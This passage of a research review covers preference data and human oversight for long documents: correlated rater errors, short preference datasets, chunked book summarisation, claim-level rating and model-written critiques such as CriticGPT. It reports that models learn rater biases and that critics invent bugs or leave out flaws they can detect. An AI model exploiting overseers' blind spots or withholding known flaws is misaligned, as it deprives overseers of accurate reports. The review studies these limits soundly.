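The APPS raters show this pattern in real data. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two raters would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, but Wen and colleagues measured 0.63. Raters therefore largely agreed about which wrong programs to accept and which correct ones to reject. They probably all relied on a few simple tests, since their judgements correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest tests (0.59) than with correctness.

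Even people who read the whole document make some of the same errors. If three readers who are each right 91.2% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. Pang and colleagues found that the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time on a sample of 367 QuALITY questions. The comparison is rough because the 91.2% and 93.5% figures come from different sets of responses, and some of the questions may be ambiguous.

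Training makes shared errors worse because a reward model can learn to predict them. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, have little effect on its scores because they don't depend on any feature of the answer. But if raters consistently prefer longer answers, length predicts their choices, so the reward model scores longer answers higher and the language model learns to write them. Wen and colleagues cite an example from Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The model's answers became longer and worse.

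Attention checks do not catch shared errors either. Pang and colleagues mixed in easy questions that a keyword search could answer, such as who spoke a certain line, with the real questions on the timed test. The timed group got 83.8% of the easy questions right, so most were clearly trying, yet they answered fewer than half of the real questions correctly.

To measure accuracy, a developer has to compare some of the labels with judgements by people who have read the whole document. Reading 50 contracts like the 60-page example would take about 140 hours at the book raters' pace. With one preference pair per contract, a measured accuracy of 60% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

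## What do developers train on instead, and do preferences from short tasks carry over?

Most preference datasets leave out long documents, which avoids the problem of annotators judging responses to documents they haven't read. Developers instead train models on long-document examples written by other models, and rely on preferences from short tasks to carry over to long ones.

### How short the existing data is

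The table gives average lengths, in tokens, for some widely used preference datasets and one private collection. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists the lengths for HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and for UltraFeedback and Capybara. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) covers the first release of Chatbot Arena votes, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers the votes up to January 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the two HelpSteer rows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the source for the last row, which covers the human preference data Meta collected for its Llama 3 models.

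| Dataset | Who chose | Prompt | Each answer | Prompt and both answers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Raters | 160 | 82 chosen, 74 rejected | 316 |
| Chatbot Arena, first release | Users | 52 | 190 | 431 |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | Users | 95 | 269 | 633 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 162 | 280 chosen, 211 rejected | 652 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Raters | 178* | 371* | 919 |
| Llama 3 (private) | Raters | 758* | 284 | 1,326 |
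| Capybara | GPT-4 | 635 | 348 chosen, 402 rejected | 1,385 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Raters | 660* | 424* | 1,507 |

Figures marked with an asterisk are computed, and the others are published averages. The HelpSteer figure is converted from characters at four per token. Meta reports 1,042 tokens for the conversation plus one answer, and subtracting the answer leaves 758.

The prompt lengths are only roughly comparable, because the sources count differently. Chiang and colleagues put the average HH-RLHF prompt at 19 tokens, while *RLHF Workflow* puts it at 160. Most of the gap is probably because *RLHF Workflow* counts the conversation before the last message as part of the prompt. The Arena rows count single messages, so they understate how much a user has read by the end of a long conversation.

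By any of these counts, the texts in this data are much shorter than those in long-document work. At the book raters' pace, reading everything in an average HelpSteer3 comparison takes about six minutes. The supply contract alone is 27 times as long as everything in that comparison.

A dataset with a low average length can still contain a few very long examples, but length limits often rule those out. Wang and colleagues limited the conversation to 2,000 words, a fifteenth of the contract's length. Researchers who reuse public datasets often drop the longer samples too. *AIR* (2025) kept only UltraFeedback samples of up to 4,096 tokens, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) kept only those of up to 2,048.

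Quality checks designed for short prompts could also discard informed ratings on long ones. For HelpSteer3, three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. On short prompts, this removes careless ratings. But suppose five raters compare the two contract summaries, and only one has read clause 41. If that rater chooses summary B and the other four choose A, the check discards the only informed rating. If there are only three raters, and two choose A while the informed one strongly prefers B, it discards the whole pair.

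### What developers use for long documents

Meta considered human annotation of long examples "largely impractical" because reading them is tedious and slow. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes Alibaba's models that accept up to a million tokens, calls such annotation expensive and unreliable. Both companies turned to synthetic (model-generated) examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before preference training in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

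Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to create three kinds of example:

- **Question answering.** Meta split long documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had a model write questions and answers from randomly chosen pieces. In training, the new model saw the whole document with each question.
- **Summarisation.** A model summarised each 8,000-token piece and then summarised the summaries. The new model learned to produce the final summary from the full document, in response to a request to keep all the important details. Meta also generated questions from the summaries, to teach the model to answer questions about a document as a whole.
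- **Code.** Meta looked for Python files that at least five other files in the same repository depended on, and removed one. The model had to identify the files that needed it and write the missing code.

The first two recipes can produce flawed examples without anyone noticing. Suppose the contract is split into five pieces. A model given only the piece containing clause 7 could write the question "How long must the supplier deliver?" and the answer "Until 2030". The new model would then learn to give that answer even with the whole contract, including clause 41, in front of it. Similarly, if the first summary of a piece leaves out clause 41, the final summary can't include it, and the new model is trained on that summary as if it were complete.

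Yang and colleagues also generated each question from a random segment, but a system that worked through the full document wrote the answer. It retrieved relevant passages, read the document piece by piece and reasoned in steps. It might find clause 41 before it answers, but no human reader confirms that it did.

Long examples made up only 0.11% of Meta's SFT data, and Meta found that a share of about 0.1% gave the best balance between performance on short and long tasks. But long examples averaged 38,136 tokens, compared with 846 for the whole mix, so they contributed about 5% of the tokens. Without them, the model lost much of the ability to handle long text that it had gained in earlier training.

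### Evidence that short training is enough

These examples show a model what an answer looks like, but not which of two plausible answers is better. Both companies used short preference pairs to teach that.

Meta found that DPO on short data alone did not harm performance on long tasks, as long as the model was already good at them after SFT. Meta suspected that this was because DPO involved fewer training steps than SFT. If so, DPO may change the model too little either to harm its handling of long documents or to improve it.

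Yang and colleagues trained models with a method similar to DPO, reusing preference pairs of up to 8,192 tokens from other Qwen2.5 models. They then tested the models on LongBench-Chat, a set of questions about long documents with answers scored out of 10. Scores rose from 7.32 to 8.08 for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 8.56 to 8.76 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 7.60 to 8.34 for Qwen2.5-Turbo.

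The earlier *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains that Alibaba kept to short tasks at this stage because reinforcement learning on long inputs was expensive and few reward models could score long tasks properly. Alibaba therefore made the choice partly out of necessity, before it had the good results. *Instella* (2025) describes an even lower limit for DPO, about 2,000 tokens, and also reports further gains on long tasks.

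Gao, Wettig and colleagues found in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) that even SFT could work without long examples. To make their model, ProLong, they continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 40 billion tokens of text, about half of them in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. For SFT they used UltraChat, a collection of conversations that average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100. They then replaced part of UltraChat with synthetic questions and summaries about long documents.

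| Synthetic share of SFT tokens | Average over six tasks | Questions about books | Summaries of legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 45.3 | 41.5 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 44.8 | 39.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 42.3 | 33.3 |

Every mix that included synthetic data had a lower average than UltraChat alone. The pattern held when Gao and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the examples with a 70-billion-parameter one, so a weak generator doesn't seem to be the reason.

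This result seems to contradict Meta's finding that long examples helped. The difference in units doesn't explain the conflict, because Meta's share measured in tokens, about 5%, falls between the 3% and 10% in the table. Gao and colleagues suggest that models in earlier studies may have had too little prior training on long text, which the synthetic examples made up for. They also note that Meta used a far larger set of short instructions, which might weaken a model's ability with long text unless some long examples are mixed in.

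Later results also conflict. In *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), short SFT data brought a Llama 3.1 base model almost level with Meta's finished version. *Instella*, however, reports a notable benefit from synthetic long examples and contrasts this result with ProLong. The disagreement could be partly due to how much long text each model had already been trained on, but none of these projects varied that factor alone.

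The ProLong result is limited evidence about preference data, because Gao and colleagues left preference training for future work. They showed that a model can learn from short examples to follow instructions on long inputs, which mostly means applying a skill it already has. Learning that a summary with clause 41 is better than a smoother one without it is a different task, which they did not test.

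### What the benchmarks measured

Some preferences carry over from short tasks more readily than others. A model can learn to be clear and direct from pairs of any length, and those qualities help as much in answers about long documents as in answers about short ones. Short pairs can also teach a model to stick to its source, if some of them include a source. It is less clear that they can teach a model to judge what matters most in a sixty-page contract, since Alibaba's limit of 8,192 tokens leaves room for only about twelve pages.

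LongBench-Chat, the basis for Alibaba's claim, can't easily separate these effects. It has 50 questions about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 in length, according to *GATEAU* (2024). *LongAlign* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that experts read all the material and wrote a reference answer to each question, which at least two experts verified. GPT-4 then scores a model's answer against the reference.

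GPT-4 almost certainly scores the answers without seeing the document. A full evaluation uses about 32,000 tokens, or 640 per question, which is far fewer than even the shortest document contains. GPT-4 can detect a missing point if the expert's answer includes it, so the benchmark measures completeness to some extent. However, the scoring instructions list correctness, helpfulness, accuracy and relevance, but not completeness. Preference training could therefore easily raise scores by making answers clearer without filling their gaps.

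Fifty questions is also a small sample. If the change in score on each question has a standard deviation of two points, which is only a guess, the average change has a standard error of 0.28. The gains of about 0.75 for two of the models would then be hard to attribute to chance, but the third model's gain of 0.20 could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues tested more kinds of work, though most of their six tests measure how well a model finds information. In one, the model looks up a value in a long list. In others, it answers questions from retrieved Wikipedia pages, ranks passages by relevance, or learns from many examples to sort items into categories. The test on summarizing legal documents comes closest to measuring completeness.

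They also tested ProLong on NoCha, a benchmark that does require judgement over a whole book. Readers of recently published novels wrote pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and a model earns credit only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, but a model can score lower because calling both claims true always fails. ProLong scored 28.4% on books of under 75,000 tokens and between 13% and 20% on longer ones.

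Training on short instruction data therefore did not make ProLong reliable at understanding whole books, but adding long synthetic data might not have fixed this. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was trained on such data, scored only 17.3% on the shorter books. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 42.0% and GPT-4o scored 55.6%, so the model's size and general ability probably mattered more. All of these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

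A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on short preference pairs and one on the same number of reliable long pairs. Experts who know the documents would then count the important points missing from each copy's summaries. LongReward compares short, long and mixed preference data, but a model labeled the long pairs. Meta and Alibaba had no reliable long pairs to compare with, and showed only that models did as well or better on their chosen benchmarks after short preference training. That is a good reason to keep short pairs in the training data, but it doesn't show that adding long ones wouldn't help.

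### Feedback from users about their own documents

Chatbot users could in principle supply the missing preference pairs for long documents, since many upload documents they already know, and the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to read them.

Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, is the closest public example of this. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with expert judgements. But the average prompt was 95 tokens, so few visitors can have been pasting in contracts. Visitors must also accept terms that allow the release of their data, which gives lawyers good reason not to use the site. Users cast an average of only 2.7 votes each over about nine months.

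Volunteers also differ from other users in ways that are hard to correct. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. For three pairs of collections, they then selected conversations with the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up patterns and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that reweighting volunteers' conversations by topic will make them resemble those of lawyers at work. This is evidence that the groups write differently, but not that they prefer different answers.

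A developer with a commercial product can collect ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, on far more private material. But users may not know their own documents well, because people often ask for a summary of something they haven't read. Suppose that 1,000 users receive summaries with a serious omission like the one in summary A. 100 of them know their document well, and 30 of those give a thumbs down. Of the other 900, 45 give a thumbs up. The flawed summaries would then have an approval rate of 60%, even though every user who knew the document and left a rating rejected them. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen when uninformed users greatly outnumber informed ones.

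A thumbs down on a single answer is also less informative than a comparison, since it doesn't identify the problem or a better answer. The most useful evidence may arrive after the user has rated the answer. A manager who approves of summary A in March may learn about clause 41 in September, when the supplier gives notice, and is unlikely to change the rating then.

To train on good ratings, a developer also needs the documents that were rated, and a company willing to share a thumbs down may refuse to share the 60-page document that received it.

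## Can raters judge a long document one piece at a time?

A developer who can't pay people to read whole documents can use chunked rating, in which each rater judges a part of a document or answer that is short enough to handle in the time available. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on novels. They trained a model to summarise whole books using preference pairs from raters who had read only short passages or other summaries.

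### Summarising a book in layers

A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, usually at paragraph breaks, and a language model summarises each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the joined text. The joining and summarising repeat until a single summary covers the whole book, which usually takes four layers. In the table, the number of layer 3 summaries is computed from the other figures.

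| Layer | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from layer 1 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 3 | Up to 8 summaries from layer 2 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 4 | The summaries from layer 3 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The same model works at every layer, because the task is always to shorten a text, usually by a factor of 5 to 10. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives summaries of what came before. A rater working on pages 5 and 6 would see those two pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

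Raters first wrote summaries, which the model learned to imitate. Later, the model wrote two summaries of the same text and a rater chose the better one. The text was a passage from the book in layer 1 and a set of joined summaries in higher layers. A model normally wrote those joined summaries, because paying people to write all the lower layers would have cost too much.

Wu and colleagues then used these choices for RLHF. They rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward between layers. If a passage summary left out a clue that the ending depends on, its reward did not fall when the final summary was bad.

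The researchers also built up the layers gradually, because labels on higher layers are of little use until the lower summaries make sense. They started with the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, then added the layer 2 summary that joins them, and moved on to the rest of the book once the model did reasonably well.

Preference labels were worth collecting for the opening passages. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparing summaries also took raters about a third as long as writing one.

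### Testing the summaries on 40 new books

To test the method, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen in training. Two raters read each book in full and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes received the same scores, but their average was well above the model's. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did significantly better after training on comparisons than after only imitating written summaries. Labels on pieces therefore improved summaries of whole books, as judged by people who had read the books.

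The six non-fiction books came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th when books were ranked by the average rating of their model summaries. Six books are too few to be sure, but a text that states its facts openly may lose less when it is split into pieces than a novel does.

Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single layer did when raters compared each of those with its own input. A rater could therefore judge the summaries at every layer to be good even though the final summary was poor. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one layer to the next.

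### When a summary becomes the standard of truth

Above layer 1, raters judged each summary against the summaries below it rather than against the book. This keeps the reading short, but raters have to accept any error in the lower summaries as fact.

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater in layer 2 would then read about a marriage proposal. If one of two new summaries mentioned the proposal and the other correctly mentioned a dance, a rater who followed the instructions would mark the correct summary as inaccurate, and the reward model would learn from that label.

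Details can also disappear between layers. Suppose that each layer keeps an important detail with probability 0.9. The chance that the detail reaches the final summary is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

Of ten such details, the final summary would keep six or seven on average. To keep nine, each layer would have to keep a given detail with a probability of about 0.974. The supply contract is shorter than a novel and would need only three layers, with about 67 passages, six summaries in the middle and one at the top. Clause 41 would then have a 0.73 probability of reaching the final summary.

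These probabilities are invented, and real ones would differ between details. A murder that seems important in one layer will probably seem important in the next, but a thirty-day notice period is more likely to disappear in the first layer, before any rater can tell that it matters. Both candidates for the final summary will then lack it.

Summarizing a book piece by piece can miss information that is spread thinly across it. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which love or resentment builds up through many small signs. Each sign is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book summary can leave out a main theme even if every passage summary is reasonable.

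Joining summaries also causes confusion about who did what. Raters reported this as the most frequent and serious problem. In a model's summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies in a crash in the first paragraph but watches her mother at a wedding in the last. According to a human reader's summary, the narrator, Finn, died and watches over the others as a ghost, while her friend Mo survived. The raters gave the model's summary 2 out of 7.

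Wu and colleagues also found that raters agreed less often when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent. These less reliable labels may help explain why training on the whole tree of summaries did not beat training on only its first part, which consists of the opening passages and the single summary that joins them. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

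The researchers suggest other possible causes: they had little computing power to tune the largest models, drew only about a third of their training tasks from layer 1, where most of the summarising happens, and couldn't rule out a bug. The result therefore doesn't prove that labels on higher layers are useless. But the model has to decide what matters across a whole book at those layers, and the experiment offers no evidence that labels there improved its decisions.

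Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the original text and use the lower summaries only as a guide. A rater puzzled by the marriage proposal could then have looked it up. They decided against this because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens, and because it would have complicated the software and made the raters' task harder. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so the token limit is largely no longer an obstacle.

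Access to the book would help raters most with false statements. A rater who doubts an isolated fact can trace it down through the layers to a passage and read it, but an omission gives the rater no statement to trace.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Raters can also split the answer into claims and keep the document whole. They judge one claim at a time against the original text, so an error in one judgement doesn't become the standard for the next.

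*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared judging a summary one piece at a time with the usual practice of giving the whole summary one score for faithfulness. Of the 162 papers on long summaries it reviewed, 73% reported no human evaluation of long summaries. Most of the others had raters judge each summary as a whole.

They tested both approaches on 120 summaries of about 200 words each, some of science fiction stories from SQuALITY and others of medical research articles. They split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, so most pieces were single clauses. Three raters marked each piece as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful pieces.

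| Source of the summaries | Spread of scores, whole summary | Spread of scores, clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical articles, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The spread is the average standard deviation of different raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. For the last row, Krishna and colleagues stopped the models from copying six consecutive words from the article.

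A smaller spread means that raters agree more, but they aren't necessarily right. The spread shrinks partly because an average of many yes-or-no judgements varies less than one overall impression. For the stories, the whole-summary scores also came from an earlier project with different raters. The fall from 11.8 to 7.3 is the fairer comparison, since Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of scores themselves.

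Both approaches ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better on average could use either. The smaller spread matters more for preference pairs, because each pair depends on the scores of two individual answers.

Raters who judged one clause at a time still had to read the document. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the sentences in a story that seemed relevant to each clause. Raters who saw automatic highlights detected planted errors with 92% accuracy, compared with 93% for raters who saw none. In a survey of five raters, three said highlights alone were not enough to judge a clause, and the other two said they were sometimes enough for stories. Nearly all said they had to read the whole document first.

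Raters worked much faster once they knew a story. Without highlights, they took a median of 116 seconds to judge each of the first five clauses of a summary, compared with a median of 41 seconds across all clauses. This is another reason to give one rater many judgements on the same document.

Judging summaries claim by claim is still slow for people who have already read the text. In a study of novels, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to split 130 summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims. Raters earned $200 per book for judging five summaries, which took about 11 hours. That is over five minutes per claim, including time to find quotations and write comments. At this pace and pay, comparing two summaries would take over four hours and cost $80.

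Medical experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) worked at a similar pace, taking about 6 minutes per fact. Splitting an answer can therefore make each judgement more reliable, but it adds work.

### Checking a sample of the claims

To save time, a developer can ask raters to check only some of the clauses in a summary. Krishna and colleagues simulated this with judgements they had already collected. When they kept the judgements for a random half of the clauses in each summary, the summaries ranked in a similar order to the one from the full set. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders) was between 0.78 and 0.89, but the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

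This correlation is somewhat inflated, because half of the judgements in the full set were also in the sample. Krishna and colleagues also warn that sampling may work less well when errors are rare. If a summary has 20 clauses and one serious error, a rater who checks half of them has a 50% chance of seeing it. If three raters each get a different random half, the chance that at least one sees it rises to 87.5%, but those who miss it may still give the summary a perfect score.

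Raters who check only a sample of each document's claims may fail to identify the better document. Suppose two research reports each contain 200 claims, with 90% correct in one and 85% in the other. If raters check 40 random claims from each report and make no mistakes, the worse report will still score as well as the better one, or higher, in more than a quarter of cases. These errors are random, so collecting more preference pairs can make up for them.

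Choosing the claims by importance can make a small sample more useful. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this for model-written research reports, which can contain hundreds of claims. PhD-level specialists chose reports on questions from their own fields and checked 40 claims in each, selected because an error in them would matter or seemed likely.

About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most were real sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, such as a wrong citation or an overstated conclusion. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. Four in five of the test claims were unsupported, so the specialists probably erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims.

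To judge even a single claim from a report, a specialist might have to find and compare several papers, including some that the report didn't cite. Building the dataset of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or over 25 minutes per claim, although those hours include three later rounds in which experts reviewed verdicts from models.

Raters agree more when the question is narrower. For *DEER* (2025), two people checked whether a cited source explicitly supported each of 100 claims sampled from research reports. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could answer by reading the cited source, without deciding whether it was right or whether other research contradicted it, so their agreement doesn't show that the reports were true.

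Someone also has to choose which texts the rater sees. To avoid overloading raters, *VeriTrail* (2025) had them check each claim against only 9 or 10 associated articles. Where at least one rater was unsure, agreement fell to an alpha of 0.38. The paper attributes some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how raters read the claim or the evidence.

Papers often give too little detail for readers to judge how raters handled such problems. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed papers that evaluate longer generated text and found that only about half included the guidelines raters had followed. Their counts, which rely on language models to sort the papers, also imply that the share of papers on such text using human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

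### Which qualities survive splitting

Splitting works best for qualities that a rater can judge from one piece and a limited amount of evidence. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions. The physicians judged some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, for up to six sentences. The table shows how well they agreed on three qualities, using Randolph's kappa, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

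| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The gain for correctness may partly reflect how few errors there were. If two raters each marked 97% of answers correct at random, without reading them, this kappa would already be 0.88 on a two-way scale. The fall for relevance is easier to interpret, because a sentence that seems off topic may be necessary background for the next one, and a rater who has to score it on its own can reasonably go either way.

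Agreement about risks was poor with both methods. The apparent improvement in the table nearly disappeared when Bologna and colleagues combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, which gave an agreement of 0.27. They think risks are hard to judge because a physician has to work out which warnings the answer should have contained. These answers averaged under 200 tokens, so the difficulty arises even when the whole text fits on a screen.

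Rating individual sentences reduced one common bias. Physicians' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged each answer as a whole and 0.99 when they judged it sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters of whole answers had confused length with quality. Scores from three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, and rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer.

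A summary can put events in the wrong order or give some material too much weight even when every claim in it is true, so rating claims one at a time misses these errors. Kim and colleagues identified both problems from raters' comments on whole summaries. Depending on the model, between 33% and 62% of summaries had errors in the order of events, and 19% to 46% gave too much weight to some material. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasised the ending, whereas the layered summaries by Wu and colleagues tended to favour earlier material.

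In the supply contract, a rater who sees only clause 7 will confirm the 2030 delivery date, because the clause that undermines it is in another piece. A summary could also pass a check of every clause even if it spent eight sentences on invoices and only half a sentence on termination.

Turning claim scores into preferences can encourage omissions. Suppose summary A makes 20 claims, all correct, but leaves out clause 41. Summary B makes 25 claims, including one about clause 41, but gets a delivery address wrong. A scores 100% and B scores 96%, so the label favours A. A model trained on many such labels could learn to make fewer and safer claims.

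Splitting a codebase into files for rating causes similar problems. If an agent renames a function and breaks a payment module it never edited, raters who are sent only the changed files won't see that module. Raters working file by file could also approve five new functions that all do the same job.

Some projects therefore still ask raters to compare long answers in full. For *ReportLogic* (2026), raters read two research reports and chose the better one on each of several aspects of logic, then overall. They received about $28 per comparison, and an expert re-examined the material and decided the final label. Reading the whole report lets a rater notice when its conclusion doesn't follow from its middle, but $28 would not pay for checking every fact.

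A developer can combine the two methods, as Bologna and colleagues recommend, by rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the answer as a whole. To find omissions, raters need to split up a reference text instead of the answer. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, the experts also took each fact from a medical review's own conclusions and checked whether the model's conclusion included it. This was easier than checking the model's facts against the full review, because the rater had only one paragraph to search.

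A lawyer could list the points that any good summary of the contract must include, including clause 41. Raters who had not read the contract could then find the gap in summary A within minutes. The lawyer would still have to read all 60 pages to write the list, but could use the same list for every summary of that contract.

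## Can model-written critiques and citations replace the reading?

A developer could use a language model, instead of a lawyer, to read the whole contract and both summaries. The model would show the rater the few passages that determine which summary is better, and the rater would check those passages instead of searching for them.

A model can help people judge an answer by writing a critique (a list of the answer's flaws) or by quoting the passages that support it. Two models can also debate, each defending a different answer. Researchers call the study of these methods scalable oversight because it aims to let people supervise models on work that people can't judge unaided.

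### What the rater has to verify

These methods depend on a flaw being easier to verify than to find, which is often true of false claims. If an answer includes the claim "The supplier has no right to end the contract early", a rater working alone may have to read for almost three hours to refute it. If a critic (a model that writes critiques) quotes clause 41, the rater can reject the claim after reading one paragraph. If the critic makes up a clause, the rater can catch that just as easily, because a search for the quoted words finds nothing.

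An omission requires more from the critic. The comment "This summary leaves out important termination terms" helps very little, because the rater still has to find those terms. The critic has to quote clause 41 so that the rater can read it and look for it in the summary, which is short. The rater also has to decide whether the omission matters, so the critic may also need to quote the schedule showing that a replacement supplier needs six months.

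A critique can't prove that an answer has no flaws. No single passage shows that a summary is complete, or that a contract contains no right of termination. If the critic reports no flaws, the rater can take this as a good sign only to the extent that the critic usually finds existing flaws.

### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Raters then received texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, each with a summary, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

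To test whether the critiques revealed real flaws, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. The same people later judged which of the raters' criticisms were valid.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
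| Valid flaws listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Going by the last two rows, invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing material, so they can help raters find omissions, at least in texts of a few pages. But they didn't save time, since raters with critiques wrote down more flaws and took slightly longer. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can make raters more thorough, but not that they can replace the reading.

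Saunders and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the assumption that critiques are easy to judge. Their raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better. The team had originally tried to help raters compare answers, which is the judgement that preference data requires, but found that task harder to work with.

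The researchers also measured whether the model could recognise flaws that it didn't state. They drew two summaries from the model and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how valid and severe the criticism was. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, so its critiques left out some of what it could detect.

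This gap didn't shrink in larger models. It also appeared on a logic puzzle, but it reversed on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. One possible explanation is that a model can notice signs of a poor summary, such as its style, without identifying a specific flaw. A model might therefore rate summary A poorly but never mention clause 41. A developer could send answers with a low score but no convincing critique to someone who reads the whole document.

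### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so that anyone rating a critique would know what it should have caught. The contractors tested each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

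Other contractors from the same pool wrote their own critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

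CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critiques often deleted some comments. Their edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to include a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

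reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Each quoted passage comes with a comment, and a critique's total is its reward model score plus λ times its number of comments. The developer sets λ. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward model score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the critique with two comments ranks higher. With λ at 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.6, so the one with five comments ranks higher.

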